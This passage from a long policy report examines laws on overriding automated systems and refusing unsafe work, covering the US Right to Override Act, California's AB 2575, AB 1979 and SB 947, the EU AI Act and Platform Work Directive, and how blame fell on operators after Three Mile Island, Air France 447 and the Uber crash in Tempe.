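The rule mainly lets the company act without waiting for its regulator. It does not give a senior operator who disagrees with the plant's managers a veto, or protect her from discipline.

The choice of approver would matter just as much in a hospital. If Adam Hart's hospital had copied the nuclear rule and made the charge nurse the approver, he would have had to ask the person who had told him to give the fluids for permission to withhold them. If the approver had been a doctor, the one who stepped in could have approved his decision, but Hart would have had to find a doctor quickly.

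### Refusing dangerous work

American law allows pilots and nuclear operators to depart from the rules in an emergency. Other American laws protect workers who simply refuse to do a dangerous job.

At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, maintenance workers had to retrieve parts from a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. In 1974 one of them fell through it and died. Less than two weeks later, a foreman ordered two others, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, to work on the screen. When they refused, the company gave them written reprimands and sent them home without pay for the last six hours of their shift. The Labor Department sued on their behalf. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation the department relied on, 29 CFR 1977.12.

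Under that regulation, a worker's refusal must be in good faith, and she must have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in her position would have to conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury and too little time for the government to remove it through its usual enforcement. Where possible, she must first have asked the employer to correct the danger.

Congress gave truck drivers and railway workers separate rights to refuse unsafe work. Under 49 USC 31105, a truck driver may refuse to drive if she reasonably fears serious injury because of the vehicle's condition and has asked for a repair without getting one. She may also refuse a trip that would break a federal safety rule, such as a route from scheduling software that she could finish only by exceeding the legal limit on driving hours. A railway worker has a similar right to refuse dangerous work under 49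 USC 20109, but the danger must be imminent, and where possible she must tell the railway that she will not continue unless it corrects the hazard at once.

| Law | Whose danger counts | Deadline to complain | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 CFR 1977.12, most private workplaces | The worker's | 30 days | Reinstatement, back pay and other relief, if the Labor Department sues |
| 49 USC 20109, railways | Not limited to the worker's | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, damages, and punitive damages of up to $250,000 |
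| 49 USC 31105, trucks | The driver's or the public's | 180 days | The same as for railway workers |

Railway and truck workers also complain to the Labor Department first, but they can take the case to federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 210 days. Workers who rely on the general regulation usually depend on the department to sue.

None of these laws removes the risk of refusing. The Supreme Court noted in *Whirlpool* that an employer may discipline a worker if a court later finds that she acted unreasonably or in bad faith. A worker who is unsure about the danger therefore has a reason to obey.

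The general regulation that protected Deemer and Cornwell is also little help to a nurse who fears for a patient, because it covers only workers who refuse to expose themselves to danger. A nurse could use it to refuse to enter a room with a serious electrical fault. Hart could not have relied on it when he refused to give the fluid, because the fluid threatened his patient's lungs, not his own. He might have had other protection, such as a state whistleblower law or a union contract.

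Congress could extend the right to cover danger to other people, as it did for truck drivers. But a driver who refuses to take out a truck with bad brakes removes the danger by leaving it parked. If a nurse refuses to give a treatment to a patient with dangerously low blood pressure, the patient still needs a different one. Hart's patient needed a doctor to order something else. A complaint to the Labor Department weeks later would not help such a patient, so the nurse needs a quick way to get another treatment as well as the right to refuse the first.

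### What the older rules have in common

The aviation and nuclear rules identify who decides. This saves time, but the person in charge may be wrong. The copilot over Überlingen understood the advisory better than the instructor but had no authority to act on it. It was also unclear who was in charge, because the airline's documents named the commander in the left seat and the Russian authorities' documents named the instructor. A hospital that gave the final say to "the clinician" would leave it similarly unclear who decides when a nurse and a doctor disagree.

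The rules also define when a person may depart from an instruction. A pilot may do so in an emergency or in response to a TCAS advisory, and a nuclear plant may do so when there is an immediate threat to the public that permitted actions would not clearly prevent. Laws on refusing dangerous work also set a test, but they protect any worker who meets it. A sepsis alert is harder to fit into such a rule, because the nurse may not know whether there is an emergency until the blood test comes back.

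Pilots and nuclear companies that depart from instructions must report what they did, and others can learn from these reports if they include the right facts. After the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light. The NTSB's account does not mention him reporting that MCAS had pushed the nose down or that he had disabled the system, and the next crew took off with the same fault.

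Training lets workers use these powers in the few seconds available. The Tupolev's pilots had learned about TCAS in a classroom, but the Boeing captain began to respond in about two seconds. The laws on refusing dangerous work do not require such training, perhaps because stopping work does not involve a difficult manoeuvre.

Pilots and nuclear operators rarely need their emergency powers, so regulators can ask for a report each time without creating much work. A nurse who receives 40 alerts in a shift may want to override several of them, and reporting just four at ten minutes each would take 40 minutes. A hospital that copied the pilot's rule would need a much shorter report for ordinary overrides, and could ask for a full one when a patient might have been seriously harmed.

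## New laws on overriding AI in the United States and Europe

Pilots have long had a legal right to depart from instructions in an emergency. Nurses and doctors have no equivalent federal right to override software, and American legislators have only recently tried to create one. A bill in the U.S. Senate would protect health workers who override AI, but it has not become law. California's legislature passed a similar bill in August 2026, but the governor vetoed it and signed two related ones. European Union law gives some people who oversee AI the authority to override it, but protects few of them from dismissal.

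### The federal Right to Override Act

Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Right to Override Act as S. 2997 in the U.S. Congress on October 9, 2025. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the software's output, such as ordering tests for a patient whom the software rates as low-risk. Adding a test that the software left out may not contradict its output, so the bill might not cover doctors who correct omissions. Omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found.

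The definition of software includes programs based on clinical guidelines as well as those that learn from data, so an ordinary drug-interaction checker would probably count. A doctor who dismisses hundreds of its warnings unread might not be protected, because the right applies only when she judges the override appropriate. But a hospital would struggle to prove that she had made no judgment.

The bill covers people licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, including home health aides and doctors who treat patients at a hospital that does not employ them. It also covers people who decide whether an insurer will pay for treatment, but not pilots or plant operators. A Cigna doctor could therefore reject a denial proposed by the PxDx system, although the bill sets no minimum time for reviewing a claim.

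Employers would have to let a professional override software "in a timely manner" when she judges that this is appropriate for the patient, or when the law requires it. If a nurse skipped a blood draw and the patient turned out to have sepsis, her protection would still depend on her judgment when she skipped it. The decision must also fall within her scope of practice, the work her licence allows. A nurse could decline to give a drug the software recommended but could not prescribe a different one.

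The bill does not define "timely". It would probably prohibit requiring a nurse to find a supervisor three floors away before overriding an alert, the example Markey gave at the Senate hearing, but it might allow requiring her to phone a doctor who answers within a minute. The bill also doesn't require employers to hire more staff, so a nurse could be allowed to override every alert but lack the time to check most of them.

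Employers would have to tell staff which AI they use and train them in how developers built it, where it may be biased, and when and how to override it. Employers would also need a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including union representatives where staff have a union. The committee would meet at least every three months to review the employer's AI policies and suggest changes. The employer would have to consider the suggestions but could reject them. Kaiser's therapists saw the same weakness in the committee Kaiser offered them.

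### Who could see a worker's override data

The bill would ban employers from sharing override data, the records of how often a worker follows or departs from recommendations, if the data would identify the worker. A hospital could not circulate a ranking of nurses by override rate. It also could not share the combined rate of two nurses on a night shift if colleagues could work out who they were. But the bill doesn't define "sharing", so it might not stop a manager from looking up a nurse's record himself.

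Two exceptions allow an employer to share the data when explaining a care decision to the patient, and in court cases and official proceedings that involve malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law. A patient who sues a nurse could therefore obtain records that the nurse's manager was not allowed to share with a colleague.

This exception is fair to the patient, who may need the records to prove what happened. But it gives a nurse who worries about lawsuits a reason to follow the software. The records might also help her, since they would include the alerts she followed and could show that she does not dismiss alerts carelessly.

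The bill lets employers keep reviewing how well their AI performs. But a hospital has to examine individual overrides to learn whether the software or a particular nurse is making the mistakes. The ban could make it harder for the hospital to send those cases to an expert, unless it first removed any details that identify the nurse.

### Penalties for employers, and what they leave out

The bill would bar employers from punishing a professional for an override that met its conditions. Forbidden punishments include dismissal, a more burdensome schedule, a bad performance review and a retaliatory investigation. A separate clause would protect people who complain about violations or discuss them with a colleague.

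The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation of these protections, and up to $769,870 for each repeat violation. Workers could also sue. A court could award them up to three times their losses and temporarily reinstate them while the case continued. It could add between $5,000 and $20,000 for each time an employer punished an override, and between $10,000 and $100,000 for each time an employer retaliated against a worker for complaining or using a right under the act. A nurse whose employer punished her for an override might be able to claim both amounts.

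The bill takes its burden of proof for complaints to the Labor Department from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. Under that law, a worker must show that her protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. This burden matters because an employer can often find a second reason to discipline someone.

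The bill does not protect a professional from a malpractice or negligence claim over an override. In the earlier model of a nurse's incentives, it would remove the penalties from her employer but leave the cost of a possible lawsuit. It also does not protect a nurse who follows a wrong recommendation, whether she trusts it or, like Melissa Beebe, follows it under protest.

### Why California tried to protect following as well

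AB 2575, which Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced on February 20, 2026, was originally broader. The version summarised in April by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the state agency that licenses therapists, banned retaliation against workers who overrode technology or asked to. It also banned retaliation for following technology that the employer had approved, and declared that workers should not be penalised for relying on such technology in good faith.

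The earlier model suggests a good reason to protect both choices. One example is the nurse who personally loses 4 units if she wrongly overrides a recommendation and 1 if she wrongly follows it, and who gives the patient's harms equal weight. Her employer's penalties make up 3 of the 4 units. The table assumes that they also make up three-quarters of the 1 unit. It shows how sure she would have to be that the software was wrong before she overrode it if a law removed those penalties.

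| Whom the law protects | Low-risk score | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 33% | 87% |
| Workers who override | 17% | 83% |
| Workers who override or follow | 18% | 89% |
| Threshold that is best for the patient | 10% | 90% |

A law that protects only overrides makes a nurse more willing to order a test the software did not recommend, but also more willing to ignore a true alert. If the law protects both choices, the consequences for her become small compared with those for the patient, and both of her thresholds for overriding move closer to the best ones. The gains are modest and depend on her caring about the patient. A nurse who thought only of herself would override at 80 percent with both protections or with neither.

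### How the legislature narrowed the bill

On April 21 the Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill, and Ortega agreed to amend it to address opponents' concerns. The committee's analysis includes the old and new wording.

| | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Banned for an override that the worker judged appropriate, or for following approved technology | Banned when "based solely" on an override or on reliance |
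| Good-faith reliance | State policy that workers should not be penalised for it | Removed |
| Technology that replaces or limits professional judgment | Employers could not use it | Removed |
| When staff would be told they may override | When appropriate for the patient, or to comply with the law | When necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law |
| Information about the software | For staff and affected patients | For staff only |

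The word "solely" made claims much easier for employers to defeat. Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse who overrode an alert and had also arrived late three times. Under the new wording, the hospital could defeat her claim by showing that her lateness was part of the reason. Under the federal bill, she would only have to show that the override contributed to her dismissal, and the hospital would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her for lateness alone.

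Removing the good-faith policy also mattered because the retaliation ban, which still covered workers who followed the software, applied only to employers. The policy had no such limit, so a nurse who followed a bad recommendation might have cited the policy to a licensing board or a court. But the policy also had a drawback, because a nurse who expects no penalty for following approved software has less reason to check it.

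The change from "appropriate" to "necessary" would have narrowed the right that employers described to their staff. If a competent nurse could either draw blood immediately or watch the patient for an hour, waiting might be appropriate without being necessary. The amended bill also preserved a worker's duty to meet the standard of care, which gave hospitals some room to discipline workers for careless overrides. By May, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences was describing the narrower ban, which used a "based solely" test.

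The bill still required hospitals and clinics to give written notice to anyone who used or viewed the software's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) shows that this requirement was still in the bill after amendments in June. The legislature removed it before sending the bill to the governor. This met one of the hospitals' main objections, but it also took out the part of the bill that would have given a nurse like Beebe more information about an alert.

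The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 15 in May. On August 28 the Senate voted 18 to 10 in favour, with 12 senators not voting, but a bill needs 21 of the Senate's 40 votes to pass. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that the Senate then agreed unanimously to reconsider it. After another amendment, both houses passed the bill on August 31.

The final version kept the ban on retaliation and let workers complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles employment complaints. It also barred developers and hospitals from arguing that a worker's failure to override was a superseding cause of harm, according to CalMatters' legislative database.

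### The arguments for and against AB 2575

The California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored the bill. The double bind Ortega described could arise wherever hospitals use AI tools. The federation estimated that 65 percent of American hospitals use them, most often to predict how inpatients' health will change. It added that staff often receive little information about how these tools work or what their limits are.

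The final version of AB 2575 declared that workers should be free to use their professional judgment, but its enforceable employment protection applied only after an employer had punished a worker. It did not require hospitals to give nurses time to check an alert or to let them decide without a doctor. Ortega therefore overstated the bill in a statement that National Nurses United published after it passed, which said that "most Californians want their nurse—not a robot—making the final call" and that AB 2575 would achieve this.

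The California Medical Association opposed the bill alongside hospitals, health plans and the California Chamber of Commerce. The California Hospital Association and its allies told the Assembly committee that the bill would "create perverse liability incentives, undermine patient safety systems" and "impair clinical quality oversight". In an August letter to the Senate, which the California Hospital Association published, the coalition applied the hospitals' complaint about corrective action to peer review as well, in which clinicians assess a colleague's work.

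The doctors' lobby opposed the bill even though it would have protected clinicians. Doctors had reasons to oppose it that staff nurses did not. Many own practices that would have had an employer's duties under the bill, and doctors also supervise nurses and take part in peer review. Associations of radiologists and pathologists, whose members often use software that reads images, also opposed it.

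Three other groups (TechNet, the Civil Justice Association of California and the Connected Health Initiative) objected to the ban on technology that replaced or limited professional judgment. They pointed out that software that finds tumours on scans has replaced part of a radiologist's judgment for years, with great benefit to patients. Almost any useful recommendation replaces some human judgment, so the objection was a good one, and Ortega removed the ban.

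The peer-review objection is harder to assess. After the veto, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* described the bill as prohibiting adverse action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". Under the amended April text, a hospital could have argued that it was punishing a careless nurse for substandard care. But the nurse could have replied that the override was the real reason, so every such case would have risked a legal dispute.

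### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's guide to California's new AI laws, reports that he considered the bill's "solely based on" standard impractical. He also objected that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

The first objection is strong, because employers often have several reasons for a dismissal and an official would have had to decide whether the override was the only one. But Ortega had accepted the word "solely" to meet opponents' concerns, and it then became a reason for the veto. The federal bill's test would be easier for a worker to meet, and American agencies already apply it to aviation whistleblowers.

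A new bill that changed that test would not resolve the objection about expertise. Suppose a hospital fires a nurse who declined to draw blood from a patient with sepsis. She says she was fired for overriding an alert, while the hospital says it was for poor care. The Labor Commissioner would need to know whether a competent nurse could have declined. A future bill could have the nursing board or an independent clinician answer that question and leave the commissioner to decide why the hospital fired her.

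The federal bill mostly avoids this problem because it protects an override that the professional judged appropriate at the time. An official would need to decide whether the professional's judgment was genuine and within their scope of practice, but not whether it was medically sound. However, a hospital might then be unable to discipline a nurse who sincerely made an incompetent decision, which is what California's hospitals feared. Any law of this kind has to either protect some bad decisions or have someone judge the quality of care.

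Newsom praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide on any new bill.

### What Newsom signed instead

Unions had put unusual pressure on Newsom, telling him that his treatment of nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of them, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The two most relevant to overrides are AB 1979, on clinical judgment, and SB 947, on how employers judge their staff.

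Starting January 1, 2027, AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and physicians to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgment whenever AI informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI perform work that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or let it direct unlicensed staff to do that work. Holland & Knight notes that administrative tools, such as appointment reminders, are exempt.

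The law does not define a right to override as the Senate bill does. But a hospital whose rules required nurses to obey every alert would find it hard to claim that they exercised independent judgment. The sepsis protocol at UC Davis would fit the new law better as the hospital describes it than as Beebe does.

SB 947 applies to employers in all industries from July 1, 2027. An employer may not discipline or dismiss a worker based only on software's output. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a personnel file, a supervisor's review or the worker's own work. The law also bans employers from using such software to retaliate against workers for exercising their rights.

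This could help a nurse whose employer scores her on how often she overrides recommendations. If a program flagged the oncology nurse in the earlier example for discipline because of her high override rate, a manager would have to find other evidence. He might then review her cases and learn that her overrides were sound.

SB 947's corroboration rule protects workers less when the software's output has influenced the other evidence. A supervisor who has seen a nurse's score may write a bad review because of it, and the employer could then cite the review as corroboration. Managers, like other busy reviewers, are tempted to approve what the software suggests. The rule does not apply if a manager decides without software to punish a nurse for ignoring a sepsis alert.

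The legislature also weakened SB 947 before passing it. *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), Lost Coast Outpost's reprint of an early version of CalMatters' story, reports that legislators removed an appeals process, workers' right to sue to make an employer comply, and coverage for contractors. A nurse working as an independent contractor would therefore have no protection under the bill.

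Another new law may help Kaiser's advice nurses more directly. It bans employers from using biometric data, such as body or voice measurements, to predict a worker's emotional state, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, told Johnson that because of her hoarse voice, she had struggled with software that scored her empathy. She called the signed bills "a big win for us", although she was unhappy about the vetoes. The law may not cover every empathy score, since software can rate how a nurse sounds to a caller without predicting what she feels.

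### A duty without matching protection

The nurses' union sponsored AB 1979 and AB 2575 as companion bills, and in April the committee gave them a shared definition of clinical decision support. Newsom signed AB 1979, which was meant to ensure that clinicians used their own judgment, but not AB 2575, which would have protected them from punishment for doing so.

A hospital could respond to AB 1979 with a policy telling nurses to assess every recommendation independently. That may count as a reasonable step, and it costs very little. But if nurses get no extra time, they will still have to follow or dismiss most recommendations without checking them. When a wrong recommendation harms a patient, the hospital can say that the nurse failed to follow its policy.

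The law's enforcement could add to this risk. Holland & Knight report that the Medical Board and other professional boards enforce it by treating violations as unprofessional conduct. Those boards mainly discipline individual licence holders. A board could clearly hold a doctor who runs her own practice responsible, but it is less clear how it would deal with a hospital company whose staffing left nobody time to think.

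The guide lists no ban on retaliation in AB 1979, no minimum time for review and no duty to show staff the reasons for a recommendation. A nurse who lost her job for using her judgment would have to rely on other laws. California courts allow employees to sue when an employer dismisses them in violation of an important public policy. A nurse could argue that AB 1979 expresses such a policy, but no court has ruled on this, because the law is not yet in force.

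AB 1979 places some burden on clinicians, but it also obliges their employers to support the independent judgment that nurses and doctors already had a professional duty to use. A union could cite the law's phrase "reasonable steps" to argue for more staff or better information. How much the law helps will depend on whether regulators treat a written policy as enough to comply.

### The therapy bill

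SB 903, the other health-care bill that Newsom vetoed, would have limited AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supporting work. Licensed professionals would have had to review and approve AI's diagnoses, treatment plans, therapeutic decisions and triage (decisions on who needs care and how urgently). The triage requirement would have applied to systems like the questionnaire that Kaiser's therapists complained about, if they used AI as the union alleges.

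One objection to the bill is that clinicians would have had to approve routine output. If software sorted 60 new patients a day and a therapist needed five minutes to review each result, she would spend five hours a day on approvals. If her employer allowed only one hour, she would have one minute per patient, and the rule would start to produce quick signatures like those that patients complained of at Cigna. A narrower bill could have required review only when the software proposed to refuse care or judged a patient to be at low risk of suicide.

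Newsom gave a broader reason, saying the bill's definitions would harm legitimate clinical tools not designed to replace psychotherapy. He supported the bill's aim, as he did with AB 2575.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals more with the means to override AI than with protecting the jobs of workers who do so. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for emergency triage and some safety software for electricity, gas and water supplies. The Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law and exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision.

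Article 14 covers the design of these systems and requires the developer to build or specify measures that let people oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and notice when it is not working properly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular case, and to stop the system safely. The requirement for a safe stop addresses a problem like the one with the 737 MAX's cutout switches, which disabled more than the faulty software.

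The article also names automation bias and requires developers to supply the system in a way that helps reviewers stay aware of this bias. The evidence that awareness helps is poor, since many of the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial still followed planted errors.

Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match made by a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer misses 40 percent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16 percent. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer knows the first has approved the match, or if both misread the same blurred photograph in the same way.

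Article 26 covers deployers, such as a hospital that uses a high-risk system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace.

The word "authority" should rule out requiring the official overseer to obey the software. But a hospital chooses the overseer, so it could name one doctor to oversee a sepsis system and leave bedside nurses with no power to override its alerts. "Support" could include enough time to check recommendations, although the article sets no minimum time and doesn't limit how many recommendations one person may review.

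Neither article bans employers from punishing workers for an override. EU whistleblower rules protect people who report violations of the AI Act, but a nurse who overrides an alert is making a decision about a patient rather than reporting a violation. The Act lets member states pass laws more favourable to workers, so a country could ban such punishment.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, before they were due to take effect. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. A sepsis alert that counts as a medical device may fall into the later group.

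### Platform workers' reviewers

The EU's Platform Work Directive combines the authority to override automated decisions with protection from dismissal. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery firms. These companies often use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts.

Article 10 requires a platform to employ enough people to oversee these automated decisions. They must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including authority to override the software. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or mistreat them for doing it. The platform must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If it finds that a decision infringed someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent a repeat, and may have to change the software or stop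 using it.

Under Article 10, an employee who oversees a delivery company's software can, for example, reject its proposal to suspend a courier who rode slowly during a storm. The company may not punish her for costing it money or lowering its efficiency figures. The article also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

This article does not give the courier a right to override the app. If the app tells him to take a dangerous road and he chooses another, he has to rely on other rules to contest a penalty. The people it protects are therefore more like a hospital's quality reviewers than its bedside nurses. Still, the article is an example of how legislators can write authority, training, staffing and job protection into one short rule.

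The directive does not specify how a platform should deal with a protected reviewer who makes bad decisions. The platform will probably argue that it may discipline a reviewer for incompetence, as long as it does not punish her for doing her job. National courts may then have to decide which of the two a platform has done, much as California's Labor Commissioner would have had to do under AB 2575.

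The AI Act applies directly across the EU, but each member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 2, 2026. It is too early to say which countries will meet that deadline. The strength of the protection will also depend on the remedies each country provides.

The table compares the measures, including the two bills that are not law.

| Measure | Permission to override | Means to override | Job protection | Protection from blame |
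|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2997 (bill in Congress) | Health professionals, including insurers' reviewers | Training and information, but no guaranteed time | Professionals who override | None; malpractice claims remain |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Care workers, through a statement of state policy | None in the final version | Workers who override or follow, if that is the sole reason for punishment | Partial; limits one defence for developers and deployers |
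| AB 1979 (from January 2027) | Licensed providers, who must exercise independent judgment | Whatever "reasonable steps" turns out to include | No specific protection | No specific protection |
| SB 947 (from July 2027) | None | None | Employees facing discipline based only on software's output | None |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | People whom the deployer assigns to oversee high-risk systems | Training, support, and controls to reverse or stop the system | None for overriding | None |
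| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 (national laws due by December 2, 2026) | Staff who oversee a platform's automated decisions | Training and enough staff | The same staff | None |

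## Why people blame the nearest worker after an automated system fails

The new laws in the United States and Europe give workers little protection from blame when software contributes to an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that responsibility tends to stay with the operator even after most of the control has moved to a machine. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

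### How control and responsibility separate

Elish starts with how companies divide work between machines and people. Designers give a machine most of the routine control because they consider it safer than a person, and keep an operator for situations they could not plan for. The rules on responsibility stay the same. Software may fly an airliner for most of a journey, but the American rule that makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft has not changed for decades.

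Safety certification can make pilots seem more to blame. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. A confusing handover can cause an accident, but no certificate covers the handover. The autopilot did what its certificate required, so only the pilot seems to have failed.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, although she expects them to influence the law. She does not oppose automation, and notes that it has made flying much safer. She also does not claim that the operators in her cases did nothing wrong, and her two main examples are accidents in which trained people made serious mistakes.

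### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, both as designed, but the valve jammed open and let cooling water drain out. The backup water supply was blocked because a maintenance worker had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier.

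The operators faced many alarms at once and had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's cooling water. They inferred the amount from the level in another tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. This was in effect a mistaken override, since the reactor needed the pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

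Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story said the operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant and recommended better control-room design, but its report stated that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

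The accident would probably have been minor if the operators had not made their mistake, but it would also have been minor if the relief valve had closed. It might never have started if managers had fixed the filters behind the clogged pipe, which had given trouble for weeks. The operators' mistake was one of several necessary causes, and singling it out was a judgment about who should have behaved differently. The operators had enough authority to override the automatic system, but they used it wrongly because of misleading instrument readings.

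### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft's computers stopped preventing the pilots from stalling it. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift, and pilots normally recover by lowering the nose.

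One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up instead, and he kept pulling after a stall warning sounded. The wings' angle to the oncoming air should have been about 3 degrees, and the plane would stall at 10. The angle reached 23 degrees and later 41, which was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

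The pilots' control sticks added to the confusion because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. One pushed forward while the other pulled back. The senior pilot returned to the cockpit but could not work out the problem either. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators blamed the crash of Air France Flight 447 on several factors, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish quotes a CNN story that described their "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". The story did not explain until its second half that Airbus had known about icing in the pitot tubes and had begun replacing them, though this aircraft still had the old ones.

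The pilots' failure was more serious than the Three Mile Island operators'. Elish herself writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, because pointing the nose down in a stall is a basic principle of flying. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated Airbus aircraft, and they had to fly by hand when the instruments were least reliable. In 1986 a newspaper had promised that the computers of an earlier Airbus would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot", but the pilots of Flight 447 lost that protection when they most needed it.

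### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

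| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle | |
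| 1.5 | Classification changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Classification changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay in braking begins | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph | |

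The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to take over in a real emergency, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if braking within Uber's limits would still prevent the crash. By then, braking within those limits could not prevent it, so the system did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded when the car was about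 12 feet from Herzberg.

Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies had worried that their radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that a standard car would have avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

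### What the operator did

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had put the phone in her purse and had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she had not touched it.

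The operator had been trained and knew the danger. Uber banned phones in its test cars and could dismiss operators who used them. Its three-week course included practice with dummies that stepped into the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

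### What Uber did

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging easier and gave both jobs to the driver. This let the company run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

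A second person could have seen Herzberg or told the operator to put her phone away. Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

Uber had given the driver a job that people do badly, which was to monitor an automated system. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB pointed to a loss of vigilance, which also affects people who review software that is rarely wrong. Streetsblog reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the drivers' task was.

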